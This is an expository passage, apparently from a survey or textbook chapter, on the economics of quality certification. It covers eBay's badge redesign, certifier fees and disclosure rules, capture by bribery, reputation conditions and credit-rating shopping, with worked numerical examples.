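eBay made a switch of this kind in 2016, when it redesigned its Top Rated Seller badge. Under the old rules, a seller lost the badge if more than 2 percent of its transactions had a defect. A defect could be an order the seller had cancelled, but it could also be neutral or negative feedback, a low star rating for the item's description or shipping time, or a buyer's claim. A careful seller could therefore lose the badge because of a slow courier or a few fussy customers.

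The new rules counted only cancellations and unresolved claims in which eBay found the seller at fault, and lowered the limit to 0.5 percent. A separate rule allowed at most 5 percent of orders to be late, and eBay now judged lateness mainly from tracking data. eBay announced the change in September 2015 and introduced it in February 2016. In *Designing Quality Certificates*, Hui, Jin and Liu (2022) followed 380,978 sellers in 336 product markets from October 2014 to August 2016.

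They illustrate the noise in the old rules with a seller that does everything right but gets some complaints anyway. If 1 percent of transactions lead to a complaint at random, a seller with 20 orders has about an 82 percent chance of staying within the 2 percent limit, since a single complaint would exceed it. A seller with 2,000 orders is almost certain to qualify. If the rate is 3 percent, the small seller qualifies about half the time, while the large one almost never does. Luck could help or hurt a small seller, depending on how critical the buyers in its market were.

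The badge was worth having under both sets of rules. Hui and colleagues compared sales of identical products in the same week and found that the badge was associated with prices 1.5 percent higher before the rule change and 1.8 percent higher after it. These premiums are small, but a seller earns them on every sale.

Sellers improved on the measures that counted towards the new badge, especially in the first month after the announcement. The clearest evidence comes from sellers who already met the new limit on defects and were close to the limit on late orders. Some just missed the late-order limit, with late rates between 5 and 6 percent, and others just met it, with rates between 4 and 5 percent. After the announcement, the late rate of the first group fell by 0.62 percentage points relative to the second. Defect rates, which already met the standard in both groups, showed no significant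 difference.

Sellers who had comfortably exceeded the new standards also did less, falling back towards them. In markets with critical buyers, the old rules had led some sellers to put in extra effort to protect themselves against unfair complaints, while others seem to have given up. Clearer rules made the extra effort unnecessary, and sellers in these markets improved less than sellers elsewhere. Example A leaves out this effect because its products are either good or bad, so a producer can't aim to be just good enough. When quality varies by degrees, a more accurate test may reduce effort among the best producers while raising it among those below the standard.

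The new rules applied to every seller, so Hui and colleagues had no untreated group for comparison. Their estimate for sellers near the limit is more convincing than the overall trends, but it measures a difference between two groups that could both have changed their behaviour. They also had no data on what the improvements cost sellers, so they could not tell whether the rule change raised total surplus.

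In the published version of the study, Hui, Jin and Liu (2025) also found that buyers valued the badge more, and were more likely to buy on eBay again, in markets where the data eBay now used were more closely related to buyers' own reports. This fits the concern that a test of inputs alone raises a product's price only if buyers believe the inputs matter.

### Effort moves to whatever the certifier tests

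A producer usually has several tasks, and a certifier tests only some of them. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem in employment to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. A bonus for work the employer can measure draws attention away from work it can't, so the employer may do better with a weaker bonus or none.

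A smoke alarm, for example, works only if both its sensor and its battery work. Suppose the producer divides its effort equally and half of the sensors and half of the batteries work, so 25 percent of alarms work. A certifier then starts testing only the sensors. If the producer shifts its effort until 80 percent of sensors but only 20 percent of batteries work, the share of alarms that can pass the test rises from 50 to 80 percent, but the share that work falls from 25 to 16 percent.

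This can happen only if the two tasks compete for the same staff or money and the producer was already making some effort on batteries. In Example A, a producer without a certificate makes no effort, so a partial test has no effort to displace. The danger is greater where a brand, professional pride or the law already leads producers to take some care over everything.

Hui and colleagues found no systematic change in three outcomes that no longer counted towards the badge: the share of items that did not match their description, the share that never arrived, and the share of feedback that was positive. However, buyers could still see each seller's feedback, so sellers still had a reason to keep them happy. In an interview with Sifat and Alam (2026), *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, the researchers advised platforms to watch for decline in whatever they don't measure, but warned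 against adding so many measures that sellers lose their focus.

Producers can also improve the test result without making the product more valuable, for example by preparing special samples for the examination. Saeedi and Shourideh call this window dressing. An employer could discourage it by paying a smaller bonus, but a certifier can't reduce the reward this way because buyers set the prices. The certifier can instead give the same grade to all results in the range where they mostly reflect window dressing, so that a producer gains nothing by moving from one result to another within that range.

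Which results to merge depends on how window dressing affects them. Suppose window dressing is an easier way to raise the average score than real work. If it only adds a few points to every score, while real work makes the outcomes more spread out, the highest scores are the best evidence of real work, so the certifier should publish those and merge the low ones. If window dressing produces the extreme scores, the certifier should merge the high ones. Under Saeedi and Shourideh's assumptions, one of these two rules gives the largest surplus, even where full disclosure would be best if nobody could game the test. To choose between the rules, the certifier has to understand how producers game its test.

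Gaming can also prevent a certificate from sorting products by quality. Saeedi and Shourideh contrast their model with *Scoring Strategic Agents*, a 2025 paper by Ball, in which people being scored can manipulate several indicators but can't improve their underlying quality. This manipulation makes quality harder to predict from the score. Measuring the same indicators more precisely wouldn't solve this, because a high score could still come from either a good product or a producer skilled at manipulating the indicators.

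## What changes when a profit-seeking certifier charges the producer?

The certificates in Examples A and B were free, but most certifiers charge a fee and want to make a profit. Suppose a certifier is still honest and accurate, but has no competitors and chooses its fee and disclosure rule to earn as much as possible. It no longer has a direct interest in better products. Its income depends on what producers will pay for a report, and a producer will pay up to the amount the report adds to its profit.

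### A label that reveals almost nothing

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a profit-seeking certifier that charges producers who know their quality and can't change it. He found that, in a class of such markets, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. The certifier can still take a large share of the surplus.

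To see how, suppose that the value of smoke alarms is evenly spread between 0 and 100 and does not depend on effort. Without a certifier, buyers pay the average value, 50, for any alarm. A certifier now offers a label, for a fee of 49, to every alarm that is worth anything at all. If all producers buy the label, buyers learn nothing from it and still pay 50 for a labelled alarm. But they assume that an alarm without the label is worthless and pay nothing for it, so a producer that refuses the label alone loses the 1 it would have kept after the fee. The certifier therefore collects 49 of the 50 that buyers pay for each alarm without improving any of them, although producers would keep the full 50 if they could all agree to refuse.

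The certifier can't take quite as much if even the worst alarm has some value. If values ran from 20 to 100, a producer could always sell without a label for 20. Labelled alarms would sell for 60 on average, so the fee could be at most 40. The certifier also needs a higher standard if some products are worth more to their owners than to buyers, since selling them would waste value. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) point out in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* that Lizzeri's certifier reveals just enough for trade to be efficient.

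Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could offer to publish exact values for a fee of 40. The maker of an alarm worth 100 would then keep 60 instead of 1. Once the best producers switched, buyers would pay less for the original label, and the next best would have a reason to switch too.

Lizzeri's near-empty label stops working when quality depends on effort. Pollrich and Wagner point out that the certifier then has to reveal information to give producers a reason to supply quality. If every product in Example A received the label, the producer would make no effort, just as it would without a certificate, and the certifier could charge nothing for the label. Stahl and Strausz observe that in Lizzeri's model the market already produces the largest possible surplus without a certifier, so certification only changes who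 gets it. When quality depends on effort, the certifier has to create a surplus before it can take a share, so it has an indirect interest in good products.

### The fee in Example A

With a free and perfect certificate, the producer in Example A chooses an effort of 0.5 and expects a profit of 25. Suppose it first signs a contract with the certifier and owes a flat fee F whatever the result. It then expects to earn

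100e − 100e² − F

The fee lowers this profit by the same amount at every level of effort, so the producer's best choice is still e = 0.5. The certifier can charge up to 25. At that fee, the certifier takes the whole surplus, and the product is as likely to be good as it was with a free certificate.

If the producer owes the fee only when the product passes, it expects to earn

e(100 − F) − 100e²

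and its best choice is e = (100 − F)/200. The fee now reduces the reward for a good product. The certifier expects to collect eF, which is highest when F = 50, and the producer responds by cutting its effort to 0.25.

| Fee | Effort | Certifier's expected income | Producer's expected profit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 25, whatever the result | 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
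| 50, only after a pass | 0.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 |

The certifier earns twice as much from the flat fee, so it has an interest in choosing the arrangement that protects the producer's effort. But this works only if the producer commits to the fee before it knows how the product will turn out. If it can make the product first and then decide whether to submit it, it will pay for an examination only when the product is good. A flat fee of 50 then has the same effect as a fee due after a pass.

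A flat fee is also risky for the producer. If the product turns out bad, the producer has spent 25 on effort and 25 on the certifier and has nothing to sell. A small firm may be unable to bear that loss, and a certifier that wants its business may have to accept payment only on success, which halves the producer's effort.

### Example B with one standard and one fee

Everyone in Example A knows the producer's costs, so the certifier can work out exactly how much to charge. In Example B, only the producer knows whether its costs are high or low, so a fee that suits one kind of producer is too high or too low for the other.

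Suppose the certifier sets one pass-fail standard, s, and one flat fee. A high-cost producer that just meets the standard earns s − s² before the fee, which is largest at s = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A profit-seeking certifier that sells to both kinds of producer therefore sets the standard at 0.5 and the fee at 0.25. The high-cost producer breaks even and the low-cost one keeps 0.125.

The certifier could instead set the standard at 1 and the fee at 0.5. The low-cost producer would then make a product of quality 1 and break even, while the high-cost producer would give up and make a worthless one. The certifier would again earn 0.25 on average, because the fee is twice as high but it has half as many customers. Mean quality would also still be 0.5, which is the quality both producers choose under the other policy. With the free pass-fail certificate, mean quality was 1.

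The certifier can earn the same 0.25 without lowering quality as much. If it keeps the fee at 0.25 but publishes each product's exact quality, the high-cost producer still chooses 0.5 and breaks even. The low-cost producer chooses 1, so mean quality is 0.75. Albano and Lizzeri prove a general version of this result in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*. The certifier earns the same profit from a threshold as from full disclosure if the threshold equals the quality that the least able producer who pays would choose under full disclosure. A certifier interested only in profit therefore has no reason to choose the rule that leads to better products.

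### Charging more for better products

The certifier can earn more if the fee depends on quality. Albano and Lizzeri allow such fees in their model, which has one producer, two buyers who bid against each other, and one certifier. Only the producer knows its ability. The parties move in the order set out earlier, except that the certifier announces a separate fee for each quality it may find.

In Example B, the certifier's most profitable policy has two labels. It awards silver at a quality of 1/3 for a fee of 0.22, and gold at a quality of 1 for a fee of 0.44. The high-cost producer takes silver and breaks even. The low-cost producer takes gold and keeps 0.06, the same as it would keep with silver. The certifier earns 0.33 on average, a third more than it would with a single standard and fee.

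It might seem better to set the silver standard at 0.5, where the certifier could charge the high-cost producer most. But the low-cost producer could also take silver. If the silver standard is s and the certifier charges the high-cost producer all it can pay, a low-cost producer that took silver would keep s²/2. The certifier has to leave it at least that much when it takes gold, so the average income is

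½ × (s − s²) + ½ × (0.5 − s²/2)

The certifier collects the first part for silver and the second for gold. The total is highest at s = 1/3. Airlines have a similar reason to keep cheap seats uncomfortable, since better ones would tempt business travellers away from the expensive seats. *Certification Design for a Competitive Market* (Haupt, Immorlica and Lucier, 2023) also reduces the certifier's problem to monopoly pricing, in a model inspired by voluntary carbon markets and educational testing.

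| Certifier's policy in Example B | Quality, low-cost producer | Quality, high-cost producer | Mean quality | Certifier's income | Mean surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, full disclosure | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Free, pass-fail, standard 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pass-fail, standard 0.5, fee 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Pass-fail, standard 1, fee 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
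| Full disclosure, fee 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Silver and gold labels | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

When ability varies by degrees, the same trade-off applies at every level. Write c for the cost of making quality q with ability a, F(a) for the share of producers with ability below a, and f(a) for how common producers of ability a are. In Albano and Lizzeri's solution, every producer that the certifier serves chooses the quality at which

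1 − ∂c/∂q = −[(1 − F(a))/f(a)] × ∂²c/∂q∂a

The left side is what a little more quality is worth to buyers minus what it costs to make. Under full disclosure, the producer raises its quality until this is zero. The right side is the extra profit the certifier would have to leave to all the more able producers. It is positive when there are more able producers, because extra quality costs them less to make. Every producer except the most able therefore chooses lower quality than it would under full disclosure. The certifier may also turn away the least able producers.

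With the costs of Example B and abilities evenly spread between 0.5 and 1, the condition gives q = a², compared with q = a under full disclosure. The most able producer still makes a product of quality 1, but the least able makes one of quality 0.25 instead of 0.5, and mean quality falls from 0.75 to 0.58. The fee rises with quality, but by less than the price does, and the increases get smaller as quality improves. At a quality of 0.25, the certifier takes half of the extra revenue from a small improvement, while close to 1 it takes almost none. Because producers keep only part of what an improvement is worth, they do too little.

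Albano and Lizzeri (1997) showed in an earlier version of the paper, *A monopolistic market for certification*, that a single buyer who could dictate terms to producers would choose this same quality. In Example B, that buyer would pay 0.11 for a product of quality 1/3 and 0.56 for one of quality 1, keeping the same 0.22 and 0.44 that the certifier collects in fees. Like the certifier, the buyer can't tell which producers have low costs, so it also asks for lower quality from high-cost producers in order to pay low-cost ones less. A monopoly certifier can therefore have the same effect on quality as a monopoly buyer, even though the buyers compete.

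Certification still helps in this model, since mean quality in Example B would be 0 without it.

### One fee for everyone and a less informative report

Certifiers often charge everyone the same fee. In Example B, the certifier can do this and still earn 0.33. It charges both producers 0.33 and keeps the same two standards, but reveals whether a product is gold or silver for only two products in three, chosen at random. It describes the rest only as certified. Half of those are gold and half are silver, so buyers pay 0.67 for them.

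The low-cost producer now expects a price of 0.89 for a product worth 1, while the high-cost producer expects 0.44 for a product worth 0.33. Compared with the two-label policy, the low-cost producer's fee and expected price both fall by 0.11, and the high-cost producer's both rise by 0.11, so neither has any reason to change its quality.

Albano and Lizzeri show how to make this substitution in general. If the best fee for quality q is P(q), its average is P, and buyers pay m for a certified product of undisclosed quality, the certifier should publish quality q with probability

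1 − (P − P(q))/(m − q)

In their model, this probability rises with quality. The most profitable policies range from full disclosure to noisy partial disclosure, so buyers can't use the amount a certifier publishes to judge how much it is holding quality down. Buyers would also need to know how the fee varies with quality.

This bears on a reform that American regulators proposed for credit rating agencies after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Agencies had commonly charged more for better ratings, and regulators thought this encouraged inflated ratings. The Cuomo reform required fixed fees paid in advance, whether or not the issuer then hired the agency to rate the deal. Pollrich and Strausz studied such a requirement in a market where quality is fixed and the certifier is honest. They found that it changes neither the certifier's maximum profit nor the amount of trade, because the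 certifier can adjust its disclosure rule. But buyers learn less, because the certifier has to give some poor products the same certificates as better ones to persuade their producers to pay the same fee as everyone else.

The result fails if the certifier can't adjust what it discloses, and it concerns products that already exist. In Example A, where the certifier reveals everything and quality depends on effort, effort is 0.5 under a flat fee and 0.25 under a fee due only after a pass.

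### Charging the buyer instead

In Stahl and Strausz's model, a certifier earns more by selling to producers than by selling to buyers, and the surplus is also larger. For example, a quarter of producers might have a product that is worth 100 to buyers and costs 50 to make, while the rest have one that is worth 20 and costs nothing to make. The average product is worth 40, so without a certifier, makers of good products could not cover their costs.

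If the producer pays, the certifier charges 50. Only producers of good products apply, and they break even. Buyers pay 100 for a certified product and 20 for any other, and they always know what they are getting. Every product sells. The certifier earns 12.5 on average, assuming examinations cost it nothing.

If the buyer pays, makers of good products charge 60, and a third of the other producers copy them, so half of the products priced at 60 are good. A buyer who sees this price has an expected gain of zero, whether they buy without checking or first pay the certifier 20 to examine the product. If buyers check two times in three, a producer of a bad product also expects to earn the same from charging 60 as from honestly charging 20. Neither always checking nor never checking would be stable, because nobody would overcharge if buyers always checked, making checks pointless, and everyone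 would overcharge if buyers never did.

A sixth of sales now fail because the buyer discovers that the product is overpriced and doesn't buy it. The surplus falls from 27.5 to 24.2, and the certifier earns only 6.7. The certifier's fee contributes to the loss. Buyers pay most for an examination when a product is equally likely to be good or bad, so the most profitable fee here is the one that leaves them most uncertain. Makers of good products still prefer that buyers pay, because the makers then earn a profit of 10 instead of breaking even.

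Stahl and Strausz also consider moral hazard by letting producers that can make the good product make the poor one instead. These producers can earn 20 without any effort, so they make the good product only if it earns them at least that much. The certifier has to cut its fee from 50 to 30 because it has nothing to sell unless someone makes a good product. It still earns more than it would by charging buyers, 7.5 against about 5.4.

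Charging buyers can instead give the larger surplus if a subsidy lets the certifier charge less than an examination costs. Occasional checks by buyers may be enough to keep producers honest, while producer-paid certification requires examining every good product. Stahl and Strausz apply this to consumer organisations such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which buys products off the shelf and sells its findings to the public. In 2012 it took in 39.5 million euros from sales and received 3.5 million from the government.

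Some evidence fits the main result. In the German car industry, suppliers request about 80 percent of tests on car modules, and the manufacturers that buy the parts request the rest. Rating agencies mostly charged investors until the 1970s, when they began to charge bond issuers. Stahl and Strausz suggest that the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 may have led agencies to examine issuers more thoroughly, at a higher cost. Their model predicts that charging issuers becomes relatively more profitable in that case. The photocopier is another possible explanation, because it made it easier for investors to share a report that only one of them had paid for.

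However, Stahl and Strausz accept that returning to charging investors could be justified for rating agencies if issuers' payments make false reports much more likely.

### How much a profit-seeking certifier chooses to test

A certifier that charges producers may also set a fee that many of them won't pay. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) studies a market in which the certifier chooses both the test and the fee. Sellers don't know the quality of their goods until they pay for the test, and they can hide a bad result, so buyers can't tell whether a seller without a certificate failed the test or never took it.

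Suppose a good is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0 to buyers, and the seller could instead keep it and get 60 or 0. A test costs the certifier 7. If the fee is 20, every seller takes the test, buyers pay nothing for an uncertified good, and the certifier makes a profit of 13 per seller. If the fee is 35, four sellers in seven take the test. Buyers know that some uncertified goods have never been tested, so they pay 30 for one. A seller who takes the test can sell for 100 after a good result and 30 after a bad one, or 65 on average. Without the test the seller gets 30, so the test is worth exactly 35. The certifier makes 28 on each test, or 16 per seller overall. It earns more when some sellers skip the test, because a seller with a bad result can then pass the good off as untested.

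As in *Coarse Grades*, a less precise test can leave buyers better informed because more sellers take part. Asseyer and Weksler show that merging all results below a cut-off, while publishing exact results above it, can lead every seller to take part, even if the certifier sets the fee. American municipal bonds fit this pattern, since their credit ratings have around 20 grades and only about half of the bonds are rated. The much coarser Energy Star label covers 96 percent of dishwashers sold in the United States. These markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

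The certifier may also choose to test less thoroughly than it could. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) distinguishes between revealing to buyers what the seller already knows and producing new information by testing the product. A used-car dealer, for example, has a fair idea of how good a car is but may not know its exact tyre wear or emissions. Celik and Strausz find that a monopoly certifier reveals everything the seller knows but limits new testing, even though testing costs it nothing.

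The certifier can learn what sellers know by offering the same uninformative certificate at many fees. If buyers can see which fee a seller paid, they can infer how confident the seller is, and a confident seller can charge more for the product. The certifier sets each fee equal to the revenue the seller then earns from the product. A seller keeps nothing whichever fee it chooses, so it has no reason to misrepresent what it knows.

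Testing is less profitable for the certifier because it gives strong sellers a way to gain from posing as weak ones. If the certifier offers weak sellers an informative test, a strong seller could choose the same contract and be more likely than a weak seller to get a good result. The certifier has to leave strong sellers more profit to prevent this. In one of Celik and Strausz's examples, the surplus is 0.25 without certification and would be 0.5 with perfect testing. The most profitable policy includes no testing, so the surplus reaches only 0.33, all of which goes to the certifier. In other cases, where information is very valuable to buyers, the certifier tests the strongest sellers perfectly and restricts testing for the rest.

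The sellers in both of these models can't improve their products. When a producer's effort affects quality, a certifier has more reason to test well. In Example A, a certifier that charges a flat fee in advance can take the whole surplus. The surplus is 25 with the perfect test and about 12 with the test that passes 90 percent of good products and 20 percent of bad ones, so the certifier would pay up to about 13 more per product for the perfect test. This incentive is weaker if the producer knows its costs before it signs, because the certifier then has to leave some of the gain to low-cost producers.

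## When does a certifier paid by the producer report honestly?

The certifiers described so far charged high fees and sometimes held back information, but they never lied. But a producer with a bad product may offer to pay for a good report, and the certifier may accept, which economists call capture. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asks when the fear of losing its reputation is enough to make a certifier refuse. One of his examples is Arthur Andersen, which certified false accounts for the energy company Enron and later collapsed. Another is a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease, and in 2002 the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. The laboratory was mainly trying to cut its costs, so a certifier can also cheat by skimping on the examination.

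### The reputation condition

In Example A, a bad product sells for 100 with a certificate and for nothing without one, so its maker would pay up to 100 for a false pass. Suppose the certifier examines one product a year. As in Strausz's model, buyers always discover a false certificate after the sale and never trust the certifier again. A certifier that takes a bribe therefore gains up to 100 now and loses all its fees from next year on.

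Write π for the certifier's honest income per year and δ for its discount factor, which is the value today of 1 received a year from now. A patient certifier has a δ close to 1. Its future fees are worth πδ + πδ² + … = πδ/(1 − δ), so it refuses every bribe if

πδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, which is the same as δ ≥ 100/(100 + π)

A certifier that charges the highest flat fee in Example A earns 25 a year, and it stays honest if its discount factor is at least 0.8. If it earns only 5 a year, it needs a discount factor of about 0.95. A firm close to bankruptcy, or a manager about to retire, may have a discount factor below 0.8.

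The condition becomes harder to meet if buyers sometimes miss a false certificate. If they discover half of the false certificates, the certifier's expected loss halves, and a certifier earning 25 needs a discount factor of 0.89. If they discover one in ten, it needs 0.98. Smoke alarms are a difficult case because most never face a fire that would expose a false certificate.

Errors in the test also make honesty harder to sustain, because a bad product may be certified by mistake rather than for a bribe. With the earlier test, which passes 90 percent of good products and 20 percent of bad ones, an honest certifier would pass a bad product about once every six years. If buyers deserted it after the first such mistake, it would need a discount factor of about 0.89 to refuse bribes, and it would eventually lose its business even if it stayed honest. But buyers who excused every certified bad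 product as a mistake would leave it no reason to refuse bribes. Pollrich and Wagner prove that, in their model, a rule that sometimes gives the best certificate to bad products never makes honesty easier to sustain than full disclosure does.

A producer can bribe a certifier with contracts instead of cash. Andersen, for example, allegedly received other lucrative contracts from Enron. A contract that costs the producer 100 may bring the certifier much less in profit. If half the value of a bribe is lost in this way, a certifier earning 25 needs a discount factor of only 0.67 to report honestly. A producer that certifies itself has no bribe to pass on, so none of this value is lost. Sony Pictures did this when it invented favourable reviews of its own films and attributed them to a newspaper, for which it had to pay a fine of 325,000 dollars.

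After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting, which made indirect bribes harder to pay. But Strausz points out that the Act also reduced the future income an honest auditor could expect, so it may have made auditors easier to bribe.

### What false certificates do to effort

A producer has less reason to make a good product if it can buy a false pass. Suppose buyers trust the certificate and pay 100 for every certified product, while the certifier secretly sells passes for a bribe of b. The maker of a bad product then keeps 100 − b, so a good product earns only b more than a bad one. Effort in Example A is the price premium divided by 200, so it is now b/200. A bribe of 100 leaves effort at 0.5, but a bribe of 20 cuts it to 0.1.

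Buyers who suspect bribery also pay less for certified products. Suppose a fifth of the makers of bad products bribe the certifier to pass them, and the bribe equals everything they gain from passing. Certified products then sell for 75, and effort falls to 0.375. If half of the makers of bad products bribe the certifier, effort falls to zero. No good products are left, so a certificate is worth nothing and the certifier can't collect fees or bribes.

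### Why low fees and competition can weaken honesty

A certifier's annual income might be 5 instead of 25 because rivals have forced it to cut its fee, or because it charges 25 but shares the work equally with four others. Either way, a false pass is still worth 100, so the certifier has less to lose and just as much to gain.

Suppose every certifier in Example A has a discount factor of 0.9. A single certifier needs a fee of at least 11 to stay honest. If two certifiers share the work, each needs a fee of at least 22. Three would each need 33, but producers will pay at most 25, so this market can support no more than two honest certifiers. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, even though examining twice as many products costs twice as much. In his model, rivals cut their fees to the lowest level at which a certifier can be honest, and at that fee only one can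 stay in business.

Certifiers stop cutting prices at the lowest fee that still gives them a reason to be honest, because buyers can see the fees and distrust any certifier that charges less. If buyers couldn't see the fees, certifiers could undercut each other until none of them had a reason to be honest.

Strausz also found that honesty can require a fee above the one that earns the certifier the most. In his model, effort plays no part and the certifier publishes exact quality. Suppose, as in the earlier smoke alarm example, that values are evenly spread between 0 and 100. The most profitable fee is 25, at which makers of alarms worth at least 50 apply. The remaining alarms sell for their average value of 25, so a false certificate is worth up to 75 to their makers. If the fee rises to 29, fewer makers apply, the average uncertified alarm is worth 29, and the highest possible bribe falls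 to 71, while the certifier's income hardly changes. The discount factor required for honesty therefore falls, but only from 0.857 to 0.854. Example A has no such effect because an uncertified product there always sells for nothing.

The same reasoning helps explain why producers hire certifiers instead of relying on their own reputations. If ten producers take turns selling one alarm a year, each sells once a decade. A producer would need a discount factor of 0.96 to keep describing its own alarms truthfully. A certifier that examines all ten producers' alarms has business every year and needs only about 0.85.

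This advantage of size depends on buyers discovering one false certificate before the certifier sells the next. Strausz assumes that producers arrive one at a time. A certifier serving a hundred producers at once could sell false certificates to all those with bad products before buyers discovered any of them, so the temptation to cheat would grow with the number of producers it serves.

### Why a less precise certificate can resist capture

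Pollrich and Wagner show that revealing less can also help a certifier stay honest. Suppose good products in Example A are worth either 60 or 140 with equal probability, so they are still worth 100 on average. Effort stays at 0.5 and the highest flat fee stays at 25. If the certifier publishes exact values, a false report is worth up to 140, and honesty requires a discount factor of 0.85. If it publishes only a pass or a fail, every certified product sells for 100, so a false report is worth at most 100 and a discount factor of 0.8 is enough.

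A vaguer certificate can make honesty easier to sustain, even when all good products are worth 100. Suppose producers pay for certification only once they know how the product has turned out. Under full disclosure, the certifier then earns at most 12.5 a year, as with the fee due only after a pass, so honesty requires a discount factor of at least 0.889. Suppose the certifier instead gives a gold label to four in seven good products, chosen at random, and a plain label to everything else. Products with a plain label are then worth 12.5 on average, so the certifier can charge every producer 12.5. Its income and the producer's effort do not change. But when it sells a gold label to the maker of a bad product, it gives up the regular fee of 12.5. It therefore gains at most 87.5 from the bribe, which lowers the required discount factor to 0.875.

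Random labels give the certifier a new temptation to take bribes, because makers of good products would also pay for a guaranteed gold label. Buyers can't detect these bribes, since a good product with a gold label looks normal. The certifier can reduce the temptation by giving good products the gold label more often, so their makers gain less from a guarantee. This also increases the reward for making a good product, so producers put in more effort.

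In Example A, the threat from makers of bad products is larger, so the certifier does not need to raise the producer's effort to stay honest. If effort cost 100e³/3 instead of 100e², a certifier with a discount factor of 0.62 could stay honest only by raising effort from 0.58, the level that earns it the most, to about 0.62. Pollrich and Wagner caution that this gain in effort is not a general result, because it depends on how buyers interpret what they see.

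They suggest their theory fits the way wine certificates, eco-labels and technical inspections often use only a few grades, while credit rating agencies, which have far more business to lose, use many. They also warn that forcing rating agencies to publish more precise information could make the agencies easier to bribe.

### Why a certifier may want to seem less accurate

Even without bribes, a certifier may not want the best possible reputation for accuracy, because makers of bad products are also customers. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, study a certifier that charges a fixed fee in advance, always passes good products and catches only some of the bad ones. Effort does not affect quality in their model. Owners of good products apply only if the price they expect, minus the fee, exceeds what the product is worth to them.

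Suppose 30 of every 100 sellers have a product worth 100 to buyers, and the other 70 have one worth nothing. The fee is 20, and owners of good products value keeping them at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100. The table shows who applies.

| Bad products the certifier catches | Price of a certified product | Applicants with good products | Applicants with bad products | Total applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
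| 50% | 40 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 75% | 80 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 80% | 100 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Greater accuracy always attracts more sellers of good products because certified products sell for more. At first, sellers of bad products also keep applying, because the higher price makes up for their greater risk of rejection. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, they stop applying, and the certifier loses more customers than it gains. The certifier earns the most when it catches about 71 percent of bad products, although buyers and sellers together would gain more from a stricter test.

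In Bouvard and Levy's model, nobody knows exactly how accurate the certifier is, so buyers and sellers judge it by its record. A certifier that seems too lax tries harder to catch bad products, while one that seems too strict deliberately does worse work to attract weak sellers in future. Bouvard and Levy quote a former senior executive of the rating agency Moody's who complained that it had tried to replace a culture of getting ratings right with a "business-friendly" one.

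The effect of a second certifier entering the market depends on whether sellers can use both. When they can choose only one, sellers of good products pick the certifier with the better reputation for accuracy, and sellers of bad products follow because a label that no good product carries is worthless. A certifier that was deliberately lax then has a reason to be stricter.

When sellers can hold certificates from two certifiers, they apply to both. Two certifiers that each catch half of the bad products will together catch three-quarters of them, if their errors are independent. The combined test may then deter too many weak sellers, so each certifier prefers to be less accurate than it would be if it were the only certifier. Credit ratings fit this arrangement. In a sample of 8,767 bonds that Bouvard and Levy cite, 99.5 percent had ratings from both Standard & Poor's and Moody's.

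### Certifier shopping

Bouvard and Levy assume that buyers can see which certifiers a seller has approached. In certifier shopping, the seller approaches several certifiers in secret and reveals only the most favourable report. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that the published reports can then be too favourable even if every certifier is honest.

Suppose a product is worth 50, and each certifier's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the product is simple, each estimate might be 48 or 52. A producer that gets two independent estimates and publishes the higher one will publish 51 on average. If the product is complex, each estimate might be 30 or 70, and the higher of two estimates will be 60 on average. With three estimates, that average rises to 65. If each estimate costs 5, a second one is worth buying only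 for the complex product.

In this model, complexity causes inflated ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp note that bond issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, so payment by the issuer alone cannot explain why ratings became inflated only shortly before the financial crisis. They suggest that assets had become complex enough to make shopping for ratings worthwhile. The example also assumes that buyers take the published estimate at face value. Buyers who knew that the producer had chosen the better of two estimates could subtract 10 from it, but they often don't know how many estimates a producer has bought.

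Shopping also weakens effort, because it works like the retake that reduced effort to zero with the unreliable test in Example A.

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model certifiers that are willing to lie and producers that can shop among them. A certifier earns its fee only if the producer likes the report enough to buy it, and some buyers of the product believe whatever the report says. Producers will pay for an inflated report mainly because of these naive buyers. Inflation is worst in a boom, when there are more naive buyers and fewer products fail, so a certifier is less likely to be caught. A second certifier can make matters worse, because a producer that dislikes one report can buy the other.

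*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) focuses on the certifier's income. According to Pollrich and Wagner, models of this type assume that some certifiers are honest by nature, but buyers can't tell which ones. An opportunistic certifier reports honestly for a while to seem like one of them. According to Bouvard and Levy, reputation makes reports more truthful in this model but does not guarantee the truth. An opportunistic certifier may lie when fees from complex products make up a large part of its income. It is then most tempted to lie when its reputation is excellent, because buyers will believe it.

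Under the reputation condition, a temporary boom is dangerous because it raises the gain from cheating but not the future income that cheating puts at risk. Suppose the certifier in Example A normally earns 25 a year, but in one exceptional year could sell two false passes instead of one. It would gain up to 200 by cheating, while its future income would still be 25 a year, so honesty would require a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.8. A certifier with a discount factor of 0.85 would therefore be honest in normal years and cheat in the boom. If the boom were permanent and also doubled the certifier's fees, a discount factor of 0.8 would be enough again.

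### When competition makes reports more informative

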